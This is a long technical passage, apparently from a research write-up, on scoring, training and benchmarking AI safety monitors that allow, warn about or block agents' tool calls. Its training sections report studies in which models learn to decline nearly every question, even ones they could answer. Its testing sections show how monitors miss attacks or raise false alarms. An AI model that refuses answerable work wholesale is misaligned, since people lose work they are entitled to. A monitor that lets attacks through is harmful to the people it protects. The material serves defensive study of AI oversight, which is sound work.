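The best verdict is the highest one for which the chance of harm at that level or above exceeds 1 − α, here 25%. Suppose a monitor assigns an action a 50% chance of doing no harm, a 30% chance of moderate harm and a 20% chance of severe harm. The 50% chance of at least moderate harm justifies a warning, but the 20% chance of severe harm is too low to justify a block. Warning also has the lowest expected penalty, at 0.725, compared with 0.975 for allowing and 0.925 for blocking. An exact-match score would have favoured "allow", because no harm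 is the most likely outcome. If the chance of severe harm rises to 30% and the chance of no harm falls to 40%, blocking becomes best, with an expected penalty of 0.80 compared with 1.00 for warning.

The weight of 4 makes mistakes at the upper border count for more when the developer compares monitors, but it doesn't make the monitor block any sooner. This is awkward for an operator who would block at a 5% chance of severe harm but warn only at a 25% chance of moderate harm. An action with a 10% chance of severe harm and no chance of moderate harm would then be risky enough to block but not to warn about. Taggart and colleagues advise public weather services against using a different risk parameter for each level, and suggest a separate warning product if they really need one. The equivalent for a monitor would be a separate check for severe harm that can block on its own, much as each check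 in MAS-Guard has its own intervention.

FIRM can also reduce the penalty for near misses. Suppose moderate harm becomes severe at ten hours of lost work, and the developer sets a discounting distance of five hours. If the monitor warns and the loss is 11 hours, it receives a fifth of the full penalty, because the loss is only one hour past the border. At 15 hours or more, it receives the full penalty. This is fairer when the borders are somewhat arbitrary, but the developer has to record the size of each loss as well as its level. The best verdict also depends on how far past the border the loss might go, so a simple probability threshold is no longer enough to determine it.

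Taggart and colleagues tried the undiscounted version on two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. An automated system and the official forecasts, which meteorologists adjust by hand, had almost the same average penalty, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official forecasts'. Both used a threshold of 25%. The official forecasts would have scored 7% better with a threshold of 34%, and the automated system 3% better with one of 16%. The official forecasts overstated the chance of heavy rain, and the automated system understated it. A developer could correct a miscalibrated monitor's thresholds in the same way, though preferably with separate data, because Taggart and colleagues found and tested the better thresholds on the same forecasts, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

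### Scores that depend on how common harm is

A fixed cost table is a weak measure of skill when harm is rare, because a monitor that allows everything can get a good average score without reading anything. Meteorologists often prefer equitable scores, which give the same expected score to every forecaster who guesses at random or always makes the same forecast. An equitable score would give no advantage to a monitor that always allows or always warns.

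Taggart and colleagues object that equitable scores put the threshold in the wrong place. With two categories, a forecaster maximizes the widely used Gerrity score by warning whenever an event's probability exceeds its base rate, meaning how often it happens overall. In the worked example, 4.7% of calls are harmful, so the monitor would flag every call with a p above 0.047, regardless of how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. If harm became ten times rarer, the threshold would fall to 0.0047 and false alarms could multiply. With three categories, the rule is so complicated that a forecaster can hardly state it or explain it to the people receiving the warnings.

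MAS-Guard used balanced accuracy to tune its prompts. This measure has the same best threshold as the two-category Gerrity score, although MAS-Guard's cap on false alarms would have limited the effect.

F1 has a different moving threshold. It ranks monitors in the same order as the critical success index, which forecasters use for rare events. Taggart and colleagues report that a forecaster maximising this index should warn whenever the probability is above a level that works out as half the forecaster's F1 so far. For the two judges that Dreadnode compared, with F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.55, the levels would be 0.32 and about 0.28. The judge with the lower F1 would have to flag at a lower probability, even if both operators weighed misses and false alarms the same way.

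Fixed targets can distort decisions as well. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to warn of at least 70% of dangerous fire-weather events, while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of all warnings. Late in the year, a forecaster who has caught plenty of events but issued too many false alarms can best meet the targets by warning only when the danger is nearly certain. A score with fixed penalties avoids this, because the penalty for each verdict doesn't depend on earlier cases.

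### What a single outcome cannot reveal

Two calls can have the same p for different reasons. One downloads a file from a server known to send a harmful version at random half the time. The other runs an encoded script that is either always harmful or always harmless, and the monitor can't determine which. In both cases p is 0.5, but a closer look would clarify only the script's risk.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether a score could reward a model for honestly reporting this difference. The model would give a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single number. The spread would be concentrated at 0.5 for the server and split between 0 and 1 for the script. They concluded that no loss function seems to reward honest spreads the way proper scores reward honest probabilities.

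Each case produces one outcome, harm or no harm, and the chance of harm is the average of the spread. That average is 0.5 for both the server call and the script call, so any given report has the same expected score on both, and the same report is best for both. A developer can apply the Brier score to the average, but that score doesn't reward the monitor for getting the rest of the spread right.

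Some training methods do produce spreads, by adding a penalty that pulls the model towards a flat spread. The developer chooses the size of the penalty, so the uncertainty the model reports depends partly on that choice. Bengs and colleagues argue that this kind of learning has to start from a prior, an assumption made before seeing any data about which probabilities are plausible.

Repeated trials would distinguish the two calls. If a tester ran each one twice, the server would do harm both times in a quarter of cases, and the script would do so in half. But a monitor in live use rarely sees the outcome of the same action twice under the same conditions.

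The difference doesn't affect the choice between allowing and blocking, because the expected losses depend only on p, but it can affect whether to escalate. With the operator's usual costs, blocking either call has an expected loss of 5. Escalating the script has an expected loss of only 1 if a reviewer can decode it. If the reviewer can't predict what the server will send, they can do no better than reject the download, so escalating it has an expected loss of 6 and the monitor should block it without asking. A score that assumes a perfect reviewer treats the two calls alike. If the developer instead records the cost of each review and whether it led to the right decision, the score can reward escalating the script and blocking the download.

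## Training a monitor on the score

A consistent score is highest for the intended verdict, but training moves a monitor towards high-scoring verdicts in many small steps. Those steps can leave the monitor warning about everything, or about nothing, even when neither behaviour scores best.

### Scoring verdicts in groups

TS-Guard, StepGuard and AdaGuard, three guard models from 2026, were all trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each training case, the model writes a group of G responses, and the training software scores each one. To calculate a response's advantage, the software subtracts the group's average score from the response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Responses that score above average have a positive advantage, and the software makes the model more likely to produce them.

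Suppose a monitor judges the same harmful call eight times and returns "block" four times, "warn" twice and "allow" twice. With a credit of 0.9 for warnings, the advantages are +0.65 for blocking, +0.42 for warning and −1.72 for allowing. If all eight responses earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the monitor learns nothing from the case.

GRPO usually includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those it started with. Developers use it to keep training from changing the model too much.

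### How developers reward guard models now

Mou and colleagues split TS-Guard's reward equally among three answers: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the action is linked to a planted attack, and whether the tool call is safe, controversial or unsafe. The last answer must match the label exactly. "Controversial" was the correct label for 706 of the 2,193 training examples, so a model that always chose it would earn that third of the reward only 32% of the time. The reward therefore doesn't encourage TS-Guard to warn about everything.

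Exact matching also does not control the balance between misses and false alarms. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that TS-Guard judged 94.4% of safe actions correctly but only 74.7% of unsafe ones. Another guard, ShieldAgent, had the opposite bias, judging 42.3% of safe actions and 96.4% of unsafe ones correctly.

StepGuard has only two verdicts, safe and unsafe. A correct verdict earns half the reward, and a correct verdict that also names the right category of risk earns all of it. Zheng and colleagues' method, Balance-GRPO, keeps these rewards but multiplies the advantage by a larger number for whichever class is rarer in the batch or has the lower accuracy.

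| Training method | Safe actions judged correctly | Unsafe actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Then ordinary GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| Then GRPO with fixed class weights | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Then Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% |

When StepGuard protected a working agent, Balance-GRPO raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 85.3% to 90.7% on one benchmark and from 60.0% to 66.7% on another. The share of attacks that succeeded rose by 0.3 percentage points on each.

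Similar accuracy on both classes does not necessarily minimize the total harm from errors. If the accuracies in the table held for the 1,000 calls in the worked example, replacing ordinary GRPO with Balance-GRPO would remove about 30 false alarms and add about 0.9 misses. The change helps only if a miss does less than about 33 times as much harm as a false alarm.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard from the bank Capital One that checks an input against a list of written policies. The guard has two verdicts, but it first rates each policy as easy or hard to apply and writes out its reasoning only for the hard ones. Like a warning, a hard rating takes time and helps only when the quick verdict would have been wrong.

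Kazemi Rad and colleagues built that comparison into the reward. Whenever the guard chose to reason, they also sampled a verdict on the same case without reasoning.

| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0, or 0.8 on an easy case |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

Without the comparison, the guard was reasoning about nearly every policy by about step 60. With the comparison and a second model grading the reasoning, the guard reasoned about 37% of policies and was about as accurate as when it always reasoned. A developer could score warnings similarly, by sampling the firm verdict the monitor would otherwise have given and rewarding the warning less when that verdict was right. The AdaGuard experiments don't test this, since the guard never warns.

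### Turning a credit into a penalty

None of these three guards gets partial credit for a warning. The closest evidence on how such credit affects training comes from language models trained to decline questions. Developers usually give these models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer.

As with the open rubric, such a penalty is equivalent to a credit for warnings. Subtracting c from the single-credit scores (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and c for a warning) and dividing by 1 − c gives 1, −c/(1 − c) and 0, so the penalty λ is c/(1 − c). GRPO's advantages stay the same, because normalizing within the group removes any constant shift or scale. In training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, reward size matters. At c = 0.9, the differences between rewards are ten times as large in the penalty form, so a KL penalty of the same weight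 has a tenth of the relative effect.

| Credit c | Penalty λ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

Training with a penalty of λ = 1 can teach a model to decline open questions usefully. But this penalty is equivalent to a credit of 0.5 for warning, and at that credit a monitor with two firm verdicts can never raise its expected score by warning. Results at λ = 1 are therefore weak evidence about monitors.

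At c = 0.9, a monitor whose firm verdicts are right 85% of the time would score higher by warning about every case, in training as on a test. Whether this happens can depend on the mix of cases. In the worked example, repeating the harmful calls until they make up half the training data lowers the accuracy of the best firm verdicts from 96.9% to 87.2%, so always warning scores higher than always giving a firm verdict. The ideal monitor would do better than both by still blocking the highest-risk calls, which are harmful more than 99% of the time in the new mix.

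### How training can end in constant abstention

*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved that training can make a model decline more often than is ideal, to the point where it declines nearly everything, including questions it would get right.

Suppose a model answers a question with probability s and is right with probability q when it does. Answering instead of declining then gains (1 + λ)q − λ points on average. Training changes the log-odds of answering, v. The reward pushes v up or down by

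s(1 − s) × [(1 + λ)q − λ],

and the KL penalty pulls it back towards its starting value, v₀, by

s(1 − s) × β(v − v₀),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Both forces contain the factor s(1 − s). It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000. A model that almost never answers produces almost no answers to score, so the reward has little effect. Making a very rare answer even rarer also barely changes the output probabilities, so the KL penalty has little effect either.

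The total KL penalty for never answering is small too. For a model that initially answered 88% of questions, it is about 2.1β. With β = 0.01, that is 0.02 points per question, so the model gains by declining every question if its answers were losing more than that. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the answer rate approached zero, but developers don't normally use that version.

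In the models that Che and colleagues analysed, collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, which means that average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ), the same number as c.
- The decision to answer depends on a limited internal signal that all the questions share, so pushing it down for hard questions also pushes it down for easy ones.
- Declining is one of the actions the model chooses between during training.

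Removing any one of these prevents the collapse. For instance, if each question had its own setting, each would move towards the right decision as the KL penalty weakened.

The average reward rises during the collapse, so a developer watching only the reward would mistake the collapse for steady progress. If a model loses points overall by answering every question, then as it stops answering, its average reward rises towards zero, the score for always declining to answer.

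Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with short factual questions and a penalty of 4.5. At that penalty, a model should answer when it is at least 82% likely to be right. To meet the first condition, they trained the model on a mix of 80% hard questions, which it got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% easy ones, which it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first word had to be one of two symbols, for answering or declining, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer.

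On 500 easy questions held out from training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was 0.00002 or less. When Che and colleagues forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

They then repeated the runs without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, which shows that penalties on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones. The gradients, which measure how strongly the reward and the KL penalty push on the weights, also matched the theory. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty on the decision to answer was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the comparison run, the reward gradient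 was 108.

A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended differently. This model started more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could get right. It collapsed by step 10 and answered about one easy question in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps. It then recovered to a median probability of answering of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The theory predicts a late recovery, but a developer with a smaller training budget would have seen only the collapse.

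### When group scoring cancels the penalty

The collapsed runs used RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which creates a different problem.

Suppose answers have become so rare that only one response in a group of eight gives an answer and the other seven decline. If the answer is wrong and λ is 9, the scores are −9 and seven zeros, and the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65. With λ = 1 the advantage is still −2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the penalty. A right answer's advantage is +2.65. Right and wrong answers therefore count equally, as if λ were 1, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Che and colleagues confirmed this by training only a small decision component on top of a frozen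 model. When answers were rarer than about one per group, λ had no effect on how fast the answer rate changed.

With large groups and more frequent answers, the intended threshold applies again. At λ = 9, if the model gets a question right 70% of the time, training can discourage answers while they are common and encourage them once they are rare. The model then settles near one answer per group, so the group size the developer chooses determines how often the model declines.

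For monitors, the same arithmetic could matter even when firm verdicts are common. The size of λ cancels in any group that contains warnings and only one other score. If a monitor always gives the same firm verdict on a particular call when it doesn't warn, its firm verdicts on that call are either all right or all wrong, so the call produces only groups of this kind. Suppose the monitor can't tell a set of calls apart, its firm verdicts are right for 85% of them, and λ is 9. A warning has the better expected score, but in training the 85% of groups that favour firm verdicts outweigh the 15% that favour warnings. The developer has set c to 0.9 but is in effect training with c = 0.5, at which a warning never has the better expected score.

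Subtracting the average without dividing, as RLOO does, keeps the penalty at its intended size but leaves the monitor vulnerable to the collapse into constant warnings. Another common fix is to discard groups whose responses all earned the same score and sample new ones. This doesn't help, because it leaves the expected push from the reward unchanged for each response sampled, as Che and colleagues prove.

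### Training a probability and warning later

To fix this, Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline from training. The model has to answer every question and report how confident it is. A strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, rewards accurate confidence reports, and a separate reward goes to correct answers. After training, ordinary code compares the confidence with a threshold to determine whether to show the answer. Since the model reports a confidence every time, the factor that weakened both forces no longer appears.

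The separate reward for correctness matters because a model can improve its Brier score by giving worse answers. If a model is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3, one minus its expected Brier score is 0.79. If it were right only 10% of the time and reported 0.1, that figure would rise to 0.91. Adding 2 points for each correct answer makes the totals 1.39 and 1.11, so the better answers earn the higher reward. Che and colleagues show that the reward for correctness must be more than 1 point to prevent a model from gaining by giving worse answers in all cases.

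A monitor that reports p, the probability that an action is harmful, can't use this trick because it can't change whether the action is harmful. The Brier score on p should therefore be enough on its own. If the monitor instead reports its confidence in its own verdict, it needs the extra reward.

The proper score also has to change with the reported confidence at every level. When Che and colleagues made the score flat below a threshold of 0.75 in a simulation, the learned confidence stopped at 0.7499 instead of moving on to the true value. A developer who scores only the errors that would change a verdict could create the same kind of flat region.

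In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In one run with the larger model, the share reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether a written probability would train as well.

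There is some evidence against the repair. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models with a reward for correctness plus a Brier score on their stated confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model in a similar way on competition mathematics, applied a threshold to its confidence and compared it with models trained to decline directly. The two approaches did equally well when mistakes carried no penalty, but the models that declined directly scored higher at every other penalty, especially when the penalty was large. A model trained to report its confidence may avoid collapse and still be less accurate near the threshold than a model trained for one particular decision.

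### Training runs that learned to decline selectively

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each penalty, and none collapsed on the mathematics problems.

| Penalty λ | Equivalent credit c | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
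| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

The model trained without a penalty was right 88.5% of the time. At that accuracy, answering every problem would lose points at λ = 10, so Che and colleagues' first condition appears to hold. But the model trained at that penalty still answered about two-thirds of the problems. Losing points on average is therefore not enough to cause collapse, as the theory predicts.

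On logic puzzles, the results came closer to the theory. With penalties of 1 to 5, the models declined 60% to 95% of hard puzzles but only about 5% to 15% of easy ones, and wrong answers fell from about 15% to below 2%. At λ = 10, the model declined 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but only about 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, it ended up declining everything. These runs had no KL penalty, so a failing KL penalty isn't necessary for collapse.

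Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model for all penalties by putting the penalty in the prompt. The share of problems it declined rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. An operator who expects the penalty to change would therefore need several monitors, each trained for a different penalty, or one that reports p.

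TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a penalty of 1. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reward often led models to refuse every question early in training. All the responses in each group then scored the same, so learning stopped. The paper attributes this "abstention trap" to the many early groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, where refusing always gets a positive advantage.

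KARL changes the reward for declining according to the other answers in the group. If any sampled answer is right, the question counts as solvable, and declining gets the same reward as a wrong answer. If none is right, declining gets a full point. In a first stage, part of the training data uses a plain reward for right answers, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to decline. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The last column applies a penalty of 1 to the published figures.

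| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |

TruthRL's reward roughly halved the number of questions the model tried to answer, but it did nearly as well as KARL by TruthRL's own scoring. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this reward declined 83% of questions and got only 11.9% right.

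KARL's test for solvable questions would not work for a monitor. A monitor that chose "allow" or "block" by coin toss would be right at least once in eight tries 99.6% of the time, so nearly every doubtful call would count as solvable and the reward would penalize warnings about it.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep TruthRL's reward but add 1 − 2q to the advantage for declining after the group calculation, where q is the share of the group's attempted answers that were right. This raises the advantage by 1 when every attempt is wrong and lowers it by 1 when every attempt is right. Changing the reward itself had worked less well because it altered the group average, which weakened the training signal when the model answered a hard question correctly.

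The evidence for TIAR is thin. It beat TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 test sets, in single runs of 20 training steps on 656 questions. Its adjustment changes sign at q = 0.5, so for a monitor it would discourage warnings in any group where more than half of the firm verdicts were right. For TIAR to work at c = 0.9, the sign would have to change at q = 0.9 instead.

### What would have to be true of a monitor

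All of these experiments on declining used questions with answers that software or another model could check. Whether a monitor would collapse in the same way depends first on how its accuracy in training compares with the credit c. AA-Omniscience, a public test of factual knowledge, uses a penalty of 1, and only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero when it launched. With that penalty, a monitor would score above zero if it were right more than half the time, so collapse becomes a risk only at higher credits. StepGuard was right 82.2% of the time in Zheng and colleagues' tests. A guard with that accuracy on its training cases would score higher by always warning if the credit were above 0.82.

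Errors in the labels lower that limit further. If 2% of the training labels are wrong, even a perfect monitor can match only 98% of them, and with c = 0.99 it would score better by warning every time. An operator might choose a credit that high if misses are very harmful. The cost-based scores from the previous section don't avoid the problem by themselves, because warning is still an action the monitor chooses during training.

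It is also unclear how much the form of the decision matters. Che and colleagues had their models decide with a single symbol before writing anything else, while guards such as TS-Guard write an analysis before giving the verdict. Reasoning first does not always prevent a model from declining everything, since one of Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle models ended up doing so even though it reasoned before deciding.

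A developer can test for collapse during training with little extra compute. The developer picks a fixed set of calls that the starting monitor judges correctly and tracks how often the monitor warns about them as training proceeds. The developer also runs the monitor on the same calls with only two options, allow and block. If warnings rise while these forced verdicts stay correct, the monitor is hedging more on calls it can still judge.

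## Testing a monitor that warns

After training a monitor, a developer has to test whether it warns about the right cases. Most public test sets label each case only "safe" or "unsafe", so a tester has to decide how to count a warning before calculating accuracy or F1. For the guard model Qwen3Guard, that decision changes the score on some test sets by more than ten points.

### Strict and loose readings

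Qwen published F1 scores on seven sets of English prompts under both the strict reading, which counts the middle verdict as unsafe, and the loose reading, which counts it as safe. The table shows the scores for the largest model, Qwen3Guard-8B.

| Test set | Strict | Loose | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 |
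| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 |

Qwen reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard-8B and discloses that it uses the better reading for each set. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a guard with only two verdicts, averages 87.0. That is three points below Qwen3Guard-8B's reported average but slightly above its average when a single reading applies to all seven sets.

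Qwen changes the reading because the test sets follow different policies. Aegis is strict about borderline prompts and OpenAI's moderation data is permissive, so no single reading suits both. An operator who knows their own policy would also choose a reading, and 90.0 is a reasonable estimate of what a good choice could achieve. But the comparison gives PolyGuard only one setting, even though a two-way guard's threshold could also have been adjusted for each set.

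An experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model separates the effect of adding the "controversial" label from the effect of choosing how to read it. Trained without the label, the model averages 85.8 on the same seven sets. Trained with it, the model averages 85.6 under the strict reading, 85.1 under the loose one, and 89.4 with the better reading for each set. Since neither reading alone beats 85.8, the whole gain comes from being able to change the reading between sets.

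In a fair comparison, the tester would decide in advance how to read a warning on each test set, using the set's written policy or separate validation data, and would let every two-way guard adjust its threshold on the same data. Ding and colleagues came close to this with FlexBench, a test set built on their severity scale. They declared a strict, a moderate and a loose policy, chose each open guard's threshold for each policy on a validation set, and reported both the average and the worst result. On prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 83.0, 75.2 and 67.1 under the three policies. Their own model, FlexGuard, averaged 81.8, and its worst score was 78.3.

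FlexGuard had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of severity scale that annotators used to label the test. On five older sets of prompts with their original labels, it averaged 84.0. Qwen3Guard-8B also averaged 84.0 under the loose reading, but 79.7 under the strict one.

A tester who fixes one reading for a competitor can make that competitor look weaker than it is. *PGuard* (2026) counts "controversial" as unsafe throughout, but calibrates its own thresholds on held-out data. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard-8B averages 87.1 on a multilingual benchmark under the loose reading and 78.9 under the strict one, while ShieldGemma-9B scores 86.0, between the two. The strict reading does far better on RTP-LX, another multilingual set. Across 30 of the set's languages, Qwen reports an average of 83.9 under the strict reading and 43.9 under the loose one.

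Testers should therefore state which reading they used. *SentGuard* (2026) does so for its own middle verdict, "uncertain". It mostly uses the strict reading, which favours early intervention, and describes the loose one as better for avoiding false alarms. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* converts every guard's output to "safe" or "unsafe", but its method description gives no rule for converting "controversial". In Ding and colleagues' figures for the same three test sets, the choice of reading changes Qwen3Guard-8B's average by about four points.

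### When the reading reverses a ranking

Mou and colleagues scored TS-Bench, their collection of agents' tool calls, under both readings. The table compares the F1 scores of their guard, TS-Guard, with GPT-4o's.

| Source of the calls | TS-Guard, strict | GPT-4o, strict | TS-Guard, loose | GPT-4o, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 90.2 | 84.8 | 55.9 | 63.9 |
| Agent Security Bench | 94.8 | 63.0 | 77.4 | 51.6 |
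| AgentDojo | 86.2 | 56.6 | 68.3 | 79.1 |

TS-Guard leads on all three sources under the strict reading, but GPT-4o leads on two under the loose reading. Mou and colleagues use the strict reading for their main results, which they call more conservative and safety-oriented.

In AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, the choice between the strict and loose readings changes the correct answers as well as the guard's verdicts, because both benchmarks label some calls "controversial". Under the strict reading, 525 of the 731 AgentHarm calls count as unsafe, so a guard that flagged every call would have an F1 score of 83.6, about a point below GPT-4o. Under the loose reading, 210 count as unsafe and the same guard would score 44.6.

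One of TS-Guard's AgentHarm results also looks wrong. Its accuracy is 79.9% when the verdict must match one of three labels exactly, but 64.8% under the loose reading. Every error under the loose reading is also an error under exact matching, so loose accuracy can't be lower if both figures come from the same verdicts. GPT-4o's lead on these calls may therefore be an artefact.

Exact matching avoids having to choose how to read a warning, but it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Yang compared AgentTrust with a list of 50 text patterns and with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's framework for controlling chatbots, running on DeepSeek-V3.

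| System and test | Exact-match accuracy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns, 300 scenarios | 49.3% | 0% | 88.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails, 300 scenarios | 44.7% | 96.2% | 0% |
| Text patterns, 630 scenarios | 37.9% | 0% | 85.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails, 630 scenarios | 55.1% | 98.4% | 0% |

The pattern list lets nearly every attack through, and NeMo Guardrails stops nearly every safe action, yet their accuracy on the first test differs by less than five percentage points. Each system fails in much the same way on the second test, but their accuracy ranking reverses because a block is the correct verdict in 55% of the scenarios, compared with 43% in the first test.

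### Every verdict against every outcome

A tester can avoid these problems by publishing how many harmful and harmless cases received each verdict. Readers can then calculate the strict, loose and exact-match scores, or weight each kind of error as they choose. For AgentDojo, where every call has a firm label, readers can work out all of these counts from Mou and colleagues' strict and loose results.

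| Verdict | TS-Guard, safe calls | TS-Guard, unsafe calls | GPT-4o, safe calls | GPT-4o, unsafe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 804 | 37 | 328 | 0 |
| Controversial | 57 | 129 | 359 | 3 |
| Unsafe | 7 | 186 | 181 | 349 |

The reversal occurs because TS-Guard used the middle verdict mostly for real attacks, while GPT-4o used it almost entirely for safe calls. The loose reading therefore turns 129 of TS-Guard's catches into misses but removes 359 of GPT-4o's false alarms.

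Even just reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately is better than giving one accuracy figure. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) does this for 28 models tested on Australian clinical rules. Kimi K2.6 got 61.8% of questions right and 23.5% wrong, and declined 14.7%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite got 66.4% right and 32.8% wrong. A clinic that sends declined questions to a person might prefer Kimi, although it ranks lower on accuracy.

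The counts also allow a comparison with monitors that don't read the cases. The comparison assumes that the middle verdict escalates to a perfect reviewer and that the penalties are the same as in the earlier example, with 100 for a miss, 10 for a needless block and 1 for a review. The first column of penalties below uses AgentDojo's mix, in which 29% of calls are unsafe. The second assumes that 1% are unsafe and that each guard's verdict rates for safe and unsafe calls are the same as in the test.

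| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 calls, 29% unsafe | Cost per 1,000 calls, 1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 3,243 | 254 |
| GPT-4o | 1,780 | 2,474 |
| Always warn | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always allow | 28,852 | 1,000 |

On the test's own mix of calls, GPT-4o has a lower loss than TS-Guard because it misses no attacks, but warning about every call would give a lower loss than either. When 1% of calls are attacks, TS-Guard's loss is a quarter of the loss from always warning, while GPT-4o's is more than twice the loss from always warning. Most of TS-Guard's loss on the test mix comes from missed attacks, which become rare when attacks do. Most of GPT-4o's loss on either mix comes from needless blocks, which become more common as the share of safe calls rises. A developer who chose between the two monitors using the test mix would therefore pick the worse one for ordinary traffic.

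Test sets usually contain far more harm than live traffic does. Yang deliberately included more attacks than a typical production system would see, to test the block verdict. Of the three sets Artificial Analysis used, ToxicChat comes from real users' prompts, and about 7% of it is toxic. A tester can correct for the difference without discarding rare attack cases, by keeping the rates for harmful and harmless cases separate and combining them at the base rate the operator expects, as in the table above. If the operator isn't sure of the base rate, the tester can show results for several.

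Another check is whether the harm rate within each verdict falls in the range where the operator wants that verdict. With these costs and a perfect reviewer, the operator wants to allow when the harm rate is below 1%, escalate when it is between 1% and 90%, and block when it is above 90%. TS-Guard's harm rates were as follows.

| Verdict | Share unsafe in the test | Share unsafe if 1% of all calls are |
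|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| Controversial | 69% | 5% |
| Unsafe | 96% | 40% |

In the test, the calls TS-Guard allowed were too risky to allow. At the lower base rate, they are safe enough, but most of the calls it blocks are harmless, so the blocked calls should go to the reviewer instead. The average risk of the calls it warns about is inside the intended range at both base rates, but that doesn't prove that each warning belongs there. An average of 5% could come from many harmless calls and a few near-certain attacks. If the monitor reports p, the tester can repeat the check for narrower groups of cases.

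### A hedging monitor against a better one

In the next example, which is invented, two monitors judge the same 1,000 actions, of which 47 are harmful.

| Verdict | Sharper monitor, harmless | Sharper monitor, harmful | Hedging monitor, harmless | Hedging monitor, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 900 | 3 | 850 | 5 |
| Warn | 33 | 8 | 103 | 40 |
| Block | 20 | 36 | 0 | 2 |

The sharper monitor warns about or blocks 97 actions and catches 44 of the 47 harmful ones. The hedging monitor warns about or blocks 145 actions and catches 42 of the harmful ones. It almost never blocks, so it blocks nothing needlessly, but it sends most of the harmful actions to a reviewer.

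The next table shows the scores of both monitors, first with a credit of 0.9 for each warning and then with the operator's costs. It also includes the two constant monitors and a version of each real monitor that blocks whenever it would have warned.

| Monitor | Points | Cost, perfect reviewer | Cost, reviewer misses 30% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper | 972.9 | 541 | 781 |
| Hedging | 980.7 | 643 | 1,843 |
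| Always allow | 953 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Always warn | 900 | 1,000 | 2,410 |
| Sharper, blocking instead of warning | 944 | 830 | 830 |
| Hedging, blocking instead of warning | 892 | 1,530 | 1,530 |

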